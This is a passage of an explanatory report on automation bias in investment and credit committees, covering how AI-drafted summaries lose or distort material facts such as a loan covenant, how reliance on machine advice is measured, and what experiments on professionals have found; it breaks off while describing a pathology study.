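# Automation Bias in Investment Committees: Over-reliance on AI Summaries and the Review Processes That Reduce It

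## How committees decide and where AI summaries enter

An investment committee is the group of senior people at an investment firm who decide whether the firm puts money into a company or some other asset. A credit committee decides whether a bank lends, how much and on what terms. Both rely largely on a memo in which an analyst or deal team condenses the source documents (accounts, contracts, filings, valuations). The members read the memo, question it and decide. Language models now do some of the condensing, which exposes committees to an old problem in working with machines. This is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and check it too little. If an AI summary gets a fact wrong or leaves it out, the committee will only find out if someone checks the source documents before the vote.

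### Who sits on them and what they vote on

In private equity and venture capital, the committee normally consists of the firm's senior partners. Decision rules vary a good deal. In AVC's *Venture Firm Investment Decisions* (2010), a partner at Union Square Ventures described a firm that required unanimity but never took a vote. Other firms did vote, usually by signing the investment memorandum, and needed a majority or a supermajority. The questionnaire behind Gompers, Gornall and colleagues' *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* also listed unanimity minus one, consensus with a veto, a scoring system, and letting each partner decide alone. Gompers and Gornall report that the median firm in that survey of 885 venture capitalists had four partners. In a small firm, the committee may therefore be everyone with a stake in the fund.

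The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, introduced its new lending handbook in a June bulletin, *Credit Risk* (2026). The OCC writes there that banks may let one officer, several officers jointly, or a committee approve loans. Large or risky loans go to more senior approvers, and the board generally approves any commercial loan big enough to hurt the bank if the borrower defaults. Credit committees typically include senior credit and risk officers, and often the heads of the lending business. The OCC says that committees pool knowledge but are slow and dilute accountability. It does not recommend any one arrangement over the others.

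Investment committees and credit committees also look for different things. An investment committee votes on whether to buy, at what price and with what rights, and it can tolerate a fair number of bad investments if the successful ones earn large returns. The venture capitalists whom Gompers and Gornall surveyed wanted, on average, 5.5 times their money back, and reported that fewer than 30% of their companies met their projections. A lender gets only its principal and interest, so a credit committee votes on the amount, pricing, collateral and conditions, and reads mostly for whatever could stop the borrower from repaying.

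Private credit funds lend to companies directly, and their investment committees decide on the loans. T. Rowe Price (2026) describes one such committee in the annual filing of a fund run by the credit manager OHA. The committee's members have spent over 25 years at OHA on average, and decisions generally need their consensus. Detailed written reports "steer the discussions" between the deal team and the committee, and every memo analyzes the loan's covenants.

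### One loan, from the file to the vote

Suppose a mid-sized packaging manufacturer asks its bank to renew a $40 million loan for three years. The loan agreement contains a covenant, a condition the borrower must keep, that net debt may not exceed 4.0 times annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of cash profit). The company has net debt of $76 million and EBITDA of $20 million, a ratio of 3.8, so it complies. But if EBITDA fell 5% to $19 million, the ratio would reach 4.0, and any higher ratio would be a breach, which would typically let the lender demand its money back or reopen the terms. The company's closeness to the limit is a material fact, meaning one that could change the decision or its terms. The bank's software drafts a memo of 60 factual statements about the company, and the covenant is one of many matters it might cover.

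The process starts with the documents in the credit file. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, advises in *General credit risk management* (2026) that a credit file should include documents such as current financial statements, financial analyses, internal memoranda, reference letters and appraisals. Here the file also includes the credit agreement and the management's forecast. AI may have been used to write some of these documents before the bank opens the file. Robbins (2026), in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop*, reports that venture investors now screen founders by how they use AI in emails and pitch decks, and a borrower could use AI to produce a forecast too.

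Next, an analyst extracts the relevant figures and terms, and software can now do much of this. In *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026), accounting advisers say that banks use AI to refresh credit scores, update collateral values and match terms within loan documents. EY's *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026) describes a global bank that applied AI to its commercial loan documents. In the packaging case, this is the step where the analyst or the software either copies the 4.0 limit from the credit agreement into the bank's working papers or misses it.

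The next step is writing the memo, and Credit Memo Builder, a product of the data company S&P Global, covers all of it. Its makers, Cheong, Singh and Nagarajan (2026), explain in *AI That's Credit Smart, Maximizes Edge whilst Minimizing Risks (Part II)* that an analyst types in instructions and can upload the firm's own documents. The system then works out which information the memo needs, retrieves it, drafts the text, runs validation checks and attaches citations. Hebbia's *How Private Equity Firms Are Using AI in the Investment Process* advertises draft committee memos that follow an investment firm's own template and draw on the data room, the online store of a deal's documents.

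A risk officer outside the lending team now reviews the proposal and sets or confirms the borrower's internal risk rating. The Basel Committee wants the people who brought in the loan kept out of this job. AI can propose a rating or recommend an outcome at this stage. This is routine in retail lending, where the OCC lists four results that automated systems produce: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The last two generally go to a member of staff. Commercial loans vary more, so a recommendation on the packaging company would more likely be a paragraph at the top of the memo, which the software that drafted the other paragraphs can also write.

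The members get the memo before the meeting. A member with eight proposals to read may well ask a chatbot to shorten the memo, which is already a summary. At the meeting, the members approve the proposal, decline it, change its terms or send it back to the team for more work. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, the bank should then have an audit trail that identifies the people and committees who gave input and who made the decision.

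Venture firms order these steps differently, with the partners' review before formal due diligence (the detailed check on a company before investing). Gompers and Gornall found that for every deal that closed, firms considered about 100, met the management of 28, reviewed 10 among the partners and carried out due diligence on about five. AI summaries used at the first look therefore cover far more proposals than those used at the final vote. Nobody is likely to catch a mistake at the first look, because a company dropped then rarely gets a second reader.

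### The terms

People use "over-reliance" and "automation bias" loosely, often for the same thing. They are worth keeping apart, along with four related terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to check it less than one should | A risk officer recalculates the ratios in a junior colleague's draft, but lets the same ratios through when software has produced them |
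| Error of commission | Acting on machine output that is wrong | The memo puts the packaging company's ratio at 3.2, and the committee renews the loan at the old interest rate on the strength of that figure |
| Error of omission | Missing something that matters because the machine output does not mention it | The memo has no line on the covenant, and nobody asks how close the company is to its limit |
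| Over-reliance | Accepting machine output when it is wrong | An analyst keeps a factory valuation that the software took from an outdated appraisal |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting machine output when it is right | The software correctly flags the 5% margin, and the analyst deletes the warning because last month's was a false alarm |
| Appropriate reliance | Accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | The analyst keeps the revenue figure, which matches the audited accounts, and corrects the repayment date, which does not match the contract |

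Automation bias is a tendency in a person that can lead to errors, though haste or a badly organised file can cause the same errors. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what someone did with a particular piece of output, whatever the reason. A reviewer can over-rely on the machine for one figure and under-rely on it for the next.

A reviewer can agree with the AI most of the time and still rely on it inappropriately. Suppose 59 of the memo's 60 statements are correct and the wrong one is the covenant ratio. A reviewer who accepts all 60 is right about 98% of them but misses the error the committee needed to know about. Experimenters therefore measure how people respond to correct and incorrect output separately. Checking every statement would catch the error, but at five minutes each, it would take one reader five hours per memo.

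### Scores, recommendations and summaries

Banks have worked with machine output for decades, mostly in the form of credit scores. A score or recommendation reduces a borrower's case to a number or a verdict, which can be wrong and which people can trust too much. But a reviewer who gets a score of 640 or a "recommended decline" also has the application, and can form a separate view from it to compare with the machine's output.

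When committee members read an AI summary instead of the documents, the summary determines which facts about the company they see. Pepper, which sells a platform for private credit investors, says in its marketing copy that investment decisions belong to the professional and that "AI changes what is on their desk when they make it." That gives the AI considerable power over the decision. If the packaging memo gives the ratio as 3.2, a member who remembers last year's figure might object. If the memo omits the covenant, it tends to look free of errors, and the usual advice to be sceptical of AI output doesn't help because there is no statement to question.

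Memos have always been selective, and an analyst pushing a deal could bury a covenant long before language models existed. Reading someone else's summary instead of the file is not new either. The Basel Committee complains that some banks in syndicated loans (loans that several banks share) rely unduly on the lead bank's analysis. If AI drafting makes a difference, it is in who has read the source documents. An analyst who writes the memo by hand has to open the credit agreement, and can probably answer when a member asks how much room the borrower has on leverage. When software drafts the memo and the analyst only edits it, nobody in the meeting may have read the agreement. Whether that happens depends on how the firm works, so an AI-drafted memo from a diligent analyst may be safer than a hand-written one from a less diligent analyst.

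The form of the AI output also affects what a firm can learn afterwards. The firm can count overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation, but it has no such record when a reader never learns of a covenant because the summary left it out.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented use by a committee is at Advent International, a private equity firm that manages roughly $100 billion. Its co-chair, James Brocklebank, described the firm's "IC Robot" on a Goldman Sachs podcast, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'Excited and terrified'*. Advent trained the system on 13 years of investment committee papers, including those for deals it turned down. The system compares the assumptions in each new memo with what happened before and flags, for instance, a profit margin that no company of that type has achieved. Brocklebank said that it prompts discussion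 but is "not a voting member or anything like that." ION Analytics' *Private equity seeks to institutionalise internal AI capabilities* describes what seems to be the same tool under the name AIEdge, and adds that EQT, a Swedish investment firm, has moved its Motherbrain system from finding deals to acting as a sounding board for the committee. Warburg Pincus, another large private equity firm, has an engine that analyses decades of its memos and board materials to inform new investments.

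These are the firms' own accounts, and none includes a measurement of whether decisions improved. The tools at Advent and EQT also question or comment on a memo, which is different from what the packaging example describes. Brocklebank says the IC Robot compares a new deal with old ones. Such a check would probably miss a miscopied covenant unless the figure looked odd next to those from past deals.

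Evidence that AI writes the papers themselves comes mainly from general use in finance. According to ION Analytics, Advent has separate AI agents that produce initial reports on companies and help analysts compile deal documents, so there may be AI-generated text on both sides of the discussion at that firm. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Turns to AI as a New Value Engine* reports that Charlesbank Capital Partners, which manages over $22 billion, uses general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise for drafting. In an Australian survey covered in InvestorDaily's *AI now a serious part of value creation among private equity firms*, 78% of respondents cited due diligence as a use of AI, and the survey's report listed memo drafting among the applications that already work well. ION Analytics is less positive, finding that firms start with summarising and document drafting, that adoption gets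 harder for due diligence and investment memos, and that tools to support the decision itself "remain nascent and comparatively shallow."

The picture in banking is narrower still. The advisers who spoke to Lugo in July 2026 were discussing loan-loss reserves, the money a bank sets aside for bad loans. They saw AI doing the preparatory work there, with a loan officer or credit committee signing off.

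The most recent figures come from Deloitte's summer 2026 survey of how 95 US fund groups value their holdings. Randall (2026), in *Private market valuation practices under pressure as AI use surges*, reports that 77% had started or increased their use of AI in the past year, compared with 35% in the 2025 survey. Of the groups using AI, 58% used it to draft valuation memos and materials, and 40% used it to take in documents and extract data. Valuation memos are similar to committee memos, which may later draw on them. Only 7% of the groups that used AI in valuation kept logs of its output or an audit trail, so the rest would struggle to establish a year later which sentences the software had written.

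## How an AI summary loses or changes what the documents say

Software that turns a long credit file into a memo usually converts the pages into text, splits the text into pieces, has a language model take notes on each piece, then combines the notes and writes the memo. Some systems skip the middle steps and give the model the whole file at once. Either way, the model can drop a fact, alter it, give it the wrong weight or make one up. When there are several steps, an early mistake tends to carry through to the later ones. The fact to follow in the packaging company's file is that net debt is 3.8 times EBITDA, against a limit of 4.0.

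### Recalling facts and condensing documents

A false statement by a language model is commonly called a hallucination, but the word covers two different failures. The model may guess when it is answering only from its training and lacks the information, or it may have the documents and still write something they don't support.

Some published hallucination rates come from tests in which the model answers from memory. Such a test might include a question about the packaging company's leverage limit without supplying the credit agreement. The agreement is private, so the right answer is "I don't know", and the test measures how often the model guesses instead. It doesn't measure how accurately the model copies the limit when it has the agreement. A bank choosing software to draft memos needs results from tests in which the model had the source documents.

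What a model retains from its training data affects its work with documents. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo forecast the next year's earnings per share from 7,114 earnings releases by 1,000 listed firms. The model had the release and the financial statements every time, yet its forecasts were worse for releases issued after its training data ended in April 2023. Its stated confidence did not systematically fall. Training data about the period and the firms probably improved its forecasts for the older releases. It would have no such advantage with a private packaging company, so tests on well-known companies may overstate how well the software performs on a bank's borrowers.

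### Reading pages and scans

Software can usually extract text directly from a digital document, but a scan is an image, so the model has to recognise the characters and work out which number belongs to which row and column. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them about images. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Across all 18, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Reading text in images was one of the hardest tasks for the models, though it was one of the easiest for people.

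When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for consistently correct answers rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In 40% of the models' failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An error that small in reading a loan agreement, such as a limit of 4.5 instead of 4.0, would look normal in a memo.

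These results don't give an error rate for scanned accounts. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and the most common visual mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. But a model that misjudges a position in a table could take a figure from last year's column, which is a good reason to check figures from scans first.

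Small error rates also add up over a whole memo. If each of the 60 statements in the packaging memo independently had a 99% chance of being right, the memo would have about a 55% chance (0.99 to the power of 60) of containing no errors.

### Splitting the file and taking notes

A model can process only so much text at a time, and long inputs cost more, so many systems split the file. Splitting causes more problems for credit agreements than for most documents because their parts depend on each other. The packaging company's agreement might define EBITDA on page 12 and set the 4.0 limit on page 87. If those pages land in different pieces, the model writes its notes on the limit without the definition, so it can't include, for instance, the fact that the definition excludes one-off gains that the company's accounts include.

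The notes an AI model takes usually have a maximum length, so not every fact fits. To test which facts are kept, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, took material from the annual reports of twelve US companies and added a paragraph to each describing a specific risk, such as a covenant with little headroom or a legal settlement. A fairly small Qwen model then took notes piece by piece. The shortest documents were 2,000 tokens long (about 1,500 words) and fitted into a single piece, but the notes still left out the added risk in all 24 cases, two for each company. At 128,000 tokens, they left it out completely in 21 of 24. The model had typically copied down revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each piece until it ran out of room, often in mid-sentence.

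The same thing happened with complete annual reports, which the software split into seven to fifteen pieces. The inserted risk did not appear in the notes for any of the twelve companies.

Liu and Liu used generic instructions and a tight length limit, and they claim the result only for their own version of the method. Software instructed to look for covenants would probably do better on them, but it might do no better on a risk that nobody thought to include in the instructions.

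Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for the three most informative sentences in each earnings release. It tended to pick sentences that came early, were easy to read, looked ahead or had a negative tone. A covenant in the middle of a credit agreement has few of these qualities, so a summary might leave it out. The model's forecasts tended to be less accurate when it had picked negative sentences, and more accurate when the ratios and trends it chose from the financial statements matched those that human analysts emphasised. An overlap one standard deviation higher was associated with a 16.8% lower error. These are correlations, so they don't prove that better choices would have produced better forecasts.

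### Combining the notes

Suppose the notes on the packaging company include net debt of $76 million, from the audited accounts, and EBITDA of $23.75 million, from management's forecast for next year. Dividing net debt by EBITDA gives 3.2, comfortably below the covenant's limit of 4.0. Both figures match a document in the file, and the division is correct, but the ratio is wrong because the covenant uses actual EBITDA, which is $20 million.

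*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about US company filings, calls failures of this sort evidence fusion failures. They include ignoring values that conflict and mishandling values that belong together. The benchmark has another category for invented trends, in which a model describes a rise or fall over several periods without enough evidence. An invented trend could easily appear in the packaging memo, because a ratio of 3.8 from the accounts followed by 3.2 from the mixed figures looks like a company paying down its debt.

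Arithmetic used to be a serious weakness of AI models. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites FAITH, a 2025 test in which top models scored 95.6% on simple lookups and close to zero on calculations with several variables. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, and the strongest ones Kelly and colleagues tested almost always got elementary calculations right. A wrong ratio in a memo written today is probably more likely to come from the wrong inputs than from a division error.

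A bank should not assume that a model with extra training on financial text will get the figures right. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) questions that assumption and points out that this training improves a model's terminology and professional tone. Those improvements make a made-up growth rate harder to spot, because the text around it reads like the work of a good analyst.

### Errors in the finished text

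*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts the false claims in AI summaries of financial text into ten types. The examples below apply these types to the packaging memo.

| Type of error | What it could look like in the memo |
|---|---|
| Entity swap | The memo gives the packaging company the 6.0 limit from its parent's loan |
| Numerical error | Net debt appears as $67 million, which lowers the ratio to 3.35 |
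| Negation flip | "The bank has not waived the covenant" becomes "the bank has waived the covenant" |
| Temporal confusion | Last year's EBITDA appears as this year's |
| Causal fabrication | The memo blames a fall in profit on energy prices, though no document links them |
| Unsupported inference | The memo concludes that the owners would put in cash to prevent a breach |
| Detail fabrication | The memo gives a test date that appears nowhere in the agreement |
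| Merging claims | The memo joins the limit from one agreement to the grace period from another |
| Omission of qualifiers | Management "hopes" to keep EBITDA at $20 million, and the memo states that it will |
| Over-generalisation | One large customer renewed its contract, and the memo has customers renewing in general |

The usual test for such errors measures faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports everything in the summary. *From Tokens to Semantics* uses a language model, GPT-4.1, for this test. The model receives the source, a list of key facts and the summary, and must identify and explain each false claim. The researchers ran this check twice and counted a summary as faulty if either run found an error.

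A single faithfulness score can hide the error that matters most. *CHI* (2026) gives the example of a summary that names the right buyer and deal but puts the price at $4.2 billion instead of $2.8 billion. A measure built to detect one kind of error, such as wrong names, would rate this summary as largely faithful. *CHI* also cites earlier research in which existing measures agreed poorly, with an average correlation below 0.45. Two vendors can both advertise high faithfulness after testing for quite different kinds of error.

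Omissions are a bigger gap. *From Tokens to Semantics* defines a hallucination as a claim that the source contradicts or doesn't support, so leaving the covenant out of a memo doesn't count as one. The closest category, omission of qualifiers, covers tentative statements that the summary turns into definite ones. The packaging memo could therefore get a perfect score and still leave the committee unaware that a 5% fall in EBITDA would take the company to its covenant limit.

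### Accurate summaries that change the decision

A better test for a committee is whether readers of the summary would reach the same decision as readers of the source. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test with AI models as the readers. The researchers took 300 management discussions from quarterly filings (the section in which managers explain the results) and 297 earnings calls, all from large US companies. GPT-5.4 mini summarised each one in 20 bullet points. Two other models then estimated, once from the original and once from the summary, the probability that the company's shares would fall by more than 5% over the next quarter, rise by more than 5% or stay in between. The researchers counted how often the most likely outcome changed.

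A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so some verdicts would change even without a summary. When the two models reread the original, their verdict changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls. When they read the summaries instead, it changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls.

The main cause seems to have been missing context. Lee and colleagues split the filings into individual facts and separated headline facts, such as a rise in sales, from context, meaning the caveats and comparisons that affect how to read them. Context made up 25% of the facts in the original filings but only 9% in the summaries. Adding the missing context back to summaries that had changed the verdict restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts. In the packaging memo, "the company complies with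 its leverage covenant" is a headline fact, and "by a margin of 5%" is context. A summary that left out the margin would be true, but it would reassure a committee that ought to be worried.

Longer summaries didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues tried up to 40 bullet points, and the verdict still changed much more often than it did on rereading. Telling the model to keep the comparisons and caveats that gave each point its meaning helped more. The share of verdicts that changed fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings, but only from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls.

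The verdict can also depend on which model writes the summary. Summaries of the same document by different models led to the same verdict only about 75% of the time. On an earnings call, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin described a possible missile-defence contract as too uncertain to quantify. One model's summary presented the contract as a main source of new growth, while another's kept the uncertainty. The first summary led to a positive verdict on the shares, and the second led to a neutral one, as did the full transcript.

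No human analysts took part, and both models giving verdicts were small. A changed verdict also isn't necessarily worse, since the verdict from the full document could be wrong. In a separate trial on a commercial forecasting product, ordinary summaries made the forecasts worse. But the forecasts improved by 8.3% over those from the full documents when software compared summaries from two models, checked their disagreements against the source and kept the better summary, which suggests that omitting the right material can help a model.

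### Tone

Early research suggested that AI summaries exaggerate the tone of the original documents. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise management discussions and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. The summaries were about a quarter to a third as long as the originals. Based on a count of positive and negative words, summaries of positive documents were more positive than the originals, and summaries of negative documents were more negative.

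Kim and colleagues thought this was mostly a good thing. The tone of the summaries explained share price movements around the announcement better than the tone of the originals did, perhaps because the model had cut the padding and cautious boilerplate that companies use to soften bad news. But in lending, some of the caution in a document is warranted, and a word count doesn't show whether the model cut a standard disclaimer or a real warning. The 2024 draft also carries a notice that the authors are re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions, so the finding is best not treated as current evidence.

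In later studies, the direction of the change varied. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of a text in about 15% of their summaries. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, the opposite of exaggeration. Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries made verdicts on companies more favorable and others made them less favorable. A bank therefore can't correct for tone with a general rule such as "discount the optimism a little". It would have to measure how the model it uses shifts the tone of its own kind of documents, and measure again after changing models.

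### When the model has the whole file

A model that can take in the entire credit file at once doesn't need to split it or take notes, which should prevent the omissions described above. Liu and Liu's main experiment tested whether a model that can answer questions about any page also draws on every page in its risk assessment.

They used the same twelve companies and inserted risks. For each company, they also made five versions with a neutral paragraph of the same length in place of the risk. The model had to choose between buying, holding and selling, and they read off the probability it gave to selling. The influence of the risk paragraph was then:

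influence = probability of "sell" with the risk paragraph − average probability of "sell" with the five neutral paragraphs

If the probability was 23.2% with the risk and 20% on average without it, the risk's influence would be 3.2 percentage points. Liu and Liu then lengthened the document from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding accounting and legal text. This text was unrelated to the company, so it should not have changed the model's answer. In separate runs, they tested whether the model could still find the risk by asking about it directly.

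| Length in tokens | Influence of the risk, in percentage points | Companies for which the model found the risk when asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 12 of 12 |

Adding any paragraph to a document shifts a model's answer slightly, so Liu and Liu also inserted irrelevant paragraphs to measure that effect. At 32,000 tokens and above, they could not distinguish the influence of the risk from that of an irrelevant paragraph. The model could state the amounts involved but gave them practically no weight.

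Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. With a 2,000-token input, the model's probability of answering "sell" differed by 23 percentage points between the mildest and worst versions. With 128,000 tokens, it differed by only 4 points. The model could still distinguish severity to some extent, putting pairs of risks in the right order 79% of the time, compared with 93% at 2,000 tokens.

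These results come from a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A version three times the size did better, with an influence of 10.5 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.4 at 128,000. Liu and Liu used a different measure for a larger commercial model, qwen3.8-max, which was its estimate of the probability of default. The risk paragraph raised that estimate by 6.1 points in the short document and 3.2 in the long one, but the test covered only twelve companies, so the decline could be due to chance. They tested none of the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may keep responding to the risk paragraph in longer documents.

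Inserted paragraphs are artificial, so Liu and Liu also ran an exploratory test on twenty real annual reports. They removed a risk that the company had disclosed and measured the change in the 27-billion-parameter model's probability of "sell". In a short excerpt, the disclosure raised that probability by 3.7 points, though the margin of error just included zero. For the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news, the increase was 4.2 points and the margin excluded zero. In the full reports, the disclosure made no difference to the probability, even though the model still answered questions about it correctly for all twenty companies.

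To find the cause, Liu and Liu examined the internals of the 9-billion-parameter model and found that it registered the risk equally well at every document length. The model can carry that information to its final judgment through a fixed-size running summary, which it updates as it reads, or through attention, which lets it look back at earlier text. When they replaced the running summary with one from a version of a short document that omitted the risk, the risk's influence on the judgment fell by about two-thirds. Blocking attention to the risk paragraph reduced it by nearly half. Liu and Liu suspect that the running summary gets diluted as more text has to fit in the same space, but they haven't shown this directly.

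They then tried several remedies. Longer reasoning, tested on the commercial model, didn't restore the influence. Repeating the risk paragraph word for word just before the decision brought the influence to only 1.3 points at 128,000 tokens. Splitting the file and deciding from the notes left it at about zero, even for the shortest documents, as one would expect when the notes didn't contain the risk.

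A targeted restatement worked. The model first answered a specific question about the risk, including the amounts, then made its decision with that answer directly in front of it and the full document still available. This raised the risk's influence on the decision to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens, and all twelve companies moved in the expected direction. The gain was smaller in other set-ups, at 5.5 points when the unrelated text came after the company's material and 4.3 in complete annual reports. A restatement written by the researchers worked about as well as the model's own.

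A model that has just restated one risk may give it too much weight compared with the others. The 8.5 points are well above the 3.2 that the same paragraph had in a short document without any help, and nobody knows what the right figure would be. The method also depends on someone knowing which question to ask, which is easy for a leverage covenant and harder for an unusual clause in a supply contract. Liu and Liu call their paper a "very preliminary draft". They tested only models, so their results don't show how a human reader would respond to the resulting recommendation.

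So an analyst reviewing the packaging company can't test the software just by asking it for the leverage limit. It may return 4.0, with the right page number, and still produce a risk assessment that doesn't reflect how close the company is to that limit. Liu and Liu recommend checking whether a meaningful change in the information changes the judgment. The analyst could raise the limit to 6.0 in a copy of the file, run the software again and compare the two risk assessments. If they are the same, the limit had no effect on the first one.

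## How far professionals over-rely on machine advice, and why

A wrong or missing covenant in an AI summary does no damage if someone notices it before the committee votes. Researchers have tested how often people notice such errors, though not with investment or credit committees. They tested pathologists, radiologists, other physicians, recruiters and large numbers of people hired online. In most of these experiments, a machine gave advice, some of it wrong, and the researchers recorded who followed it.

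### Measuring reliance

The obvious measure is how often people agree with the machine. But an analyst who would have approved a loan anyway isn't relying on the software that recommends approval. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree:

reliance level = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

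The reliance level, Pr(a = y_AI | y_H ≠ y_AI), is the probability that a reviewer ends up with the AI's answer, given that the two disagreed beforehand. Here a is the reviewer's final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation, and y_H is what the reviewer would have recommended before seeing it. Pr stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". To measure y_H, experimenters usually have people answer alone first and then again with the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used a multi-step procedure like this.

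A high level of reliance doesn't prove over-reliance. Suppose four analysts each disagree with their software on 20 loans. Each loan can only be approved or declined, so either the analyst or the software is right in every disagreement. Suppose also that a perfect reader of the file could always tell which.

| Analyst | Loans on which the AI was right | Loans on which the analyst followed the AI | Reliance level | Correct final decisions | Problem |
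|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 18 of 20 | 18, all of them correctly | 90% | 20 | None |
| Boyd | 10 of 20 | 18, of which 10 correctly | 90% | 12 | Follows too often |
| Cruz | 18 of 20 | 10, all of them correctly | 50% | 12 | Follows too seldom |
| Diaz | 10 of 20 | 10, of which 5 correctly | 50% | 10 | Follows on the wrong loans |

Ames and Boyd rely on their software equally, but Boyd's is much worse and Boyd hasn't adjusted for that. Diaz follows the software exactly as often as its quality warrants, but gets half the decisions wrong.

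Guo and colleagues separate Boyd's problem from Diaz's with two formulas:

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / Δ

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / Δ

R is the best possible score and B is the reviewer's actual score. R_m is the best score the reviewer could get by following the AI just as often but choosing the cases perfectly. Δ is R minus the score from always trusting the AI or always trusting the human, whichever is higher. For Boyd, R is 20, R_m and B are both 12, and Δ is 10, so the reliance loss, (R − R_m)/Δ, is 0.8 and the discrimination loss, (R_m − B)/Δ, is zero. For Diaz, R and R_m are both 20 and B is 10, so the reliance loss is zero and the discrimination loss is 1. Telling Boyd how often the software is wrong would probably help, while Diaz needs a better way of judging individual loans.

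Real files don't always show whether the reviewer or the software is right. If the software is right in 18 of 20 disagreements and nothing in the files identifies the two exceptions, the sensible policy is to follow it every time and accept two mistakes. Under the ordinary definition, both mistakes count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues would not call the reviewer over-reliant, because they compare people with the best a rational reader could do with the same information. A bank needs the ordinary measure to count the errors that got through, and Guo's to determine whether a reviewer could have stopped them.

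### Measuring reliance on a summary

None of this works for a summary that makes no recommendation, because there is no y_AI to agree or disagree with. Researchers would instead have to take a memo they know to be accurate, change some statements, delete a material fact and hand it to reviewers along with the source documents. They could then count three things:

- the share of planted errors that reviewers flag
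- the share of missing material facts that reviewers ask about
- the share of correct statements that reviewers wrongly flag.

The last count is necessary because someone who objected to every sentence would find all the errors. To study facts missing from the summary, the researchers would also need a group that reads the documents without any summary. If only half of that group mentions the covenant, the summary can't explain all the cases in which other reviewers miss it.

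*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment along these lines. The researchers paid 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and modelled the errors on ones language models had made in earlier work.

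Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the figure was misspelled or invented, and about 77% of those in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% when the figure broke the rules on what counts as emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Another table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

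By analogy, a reviewer who compares the packaging memo with the credit agreement has a good chance of spotting a limit of 4.5 where the agreement has 4.0. A ratio of 3.2 that uses forecast EBITDA is more like the errors that participants missed, because the reviewer has to know that the covenant uses actual EBITDA. Credit analysts know far more about covenants than the participants did about emissions, so their detection rates should be higher. But Beck's participants had a single table beside each claim, which committee members lack. Every error in the experiment was a false statement, so it did not test whether people notice omissions.

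### Origins in aviation

The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, credit the term to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who were concerned in the 1990s that people use automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. The distinction between errors of omission and commission comes from the same research.

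In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their conclusion that complacency and automation bias both come from how people allocate attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling well. A committee member with eight memos to read before Thursday is in much the same position. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, telling that member to be more careful with the AI-drafted memos won't achieve much unless something else gets less attention.

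Later experiments also found automation bias in people who had only one task. Rosbach and colleagues note that the difficulty of verifying the output may explain these cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that users defer more to an output when it is harder to corroborate.

### What happened when professionals got wrong advice

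Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine, because a case can have a known right answer and hospitals already use the tools. Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with estimates from a real AI system, including its real mistakes. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for a common type of DNA test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share.

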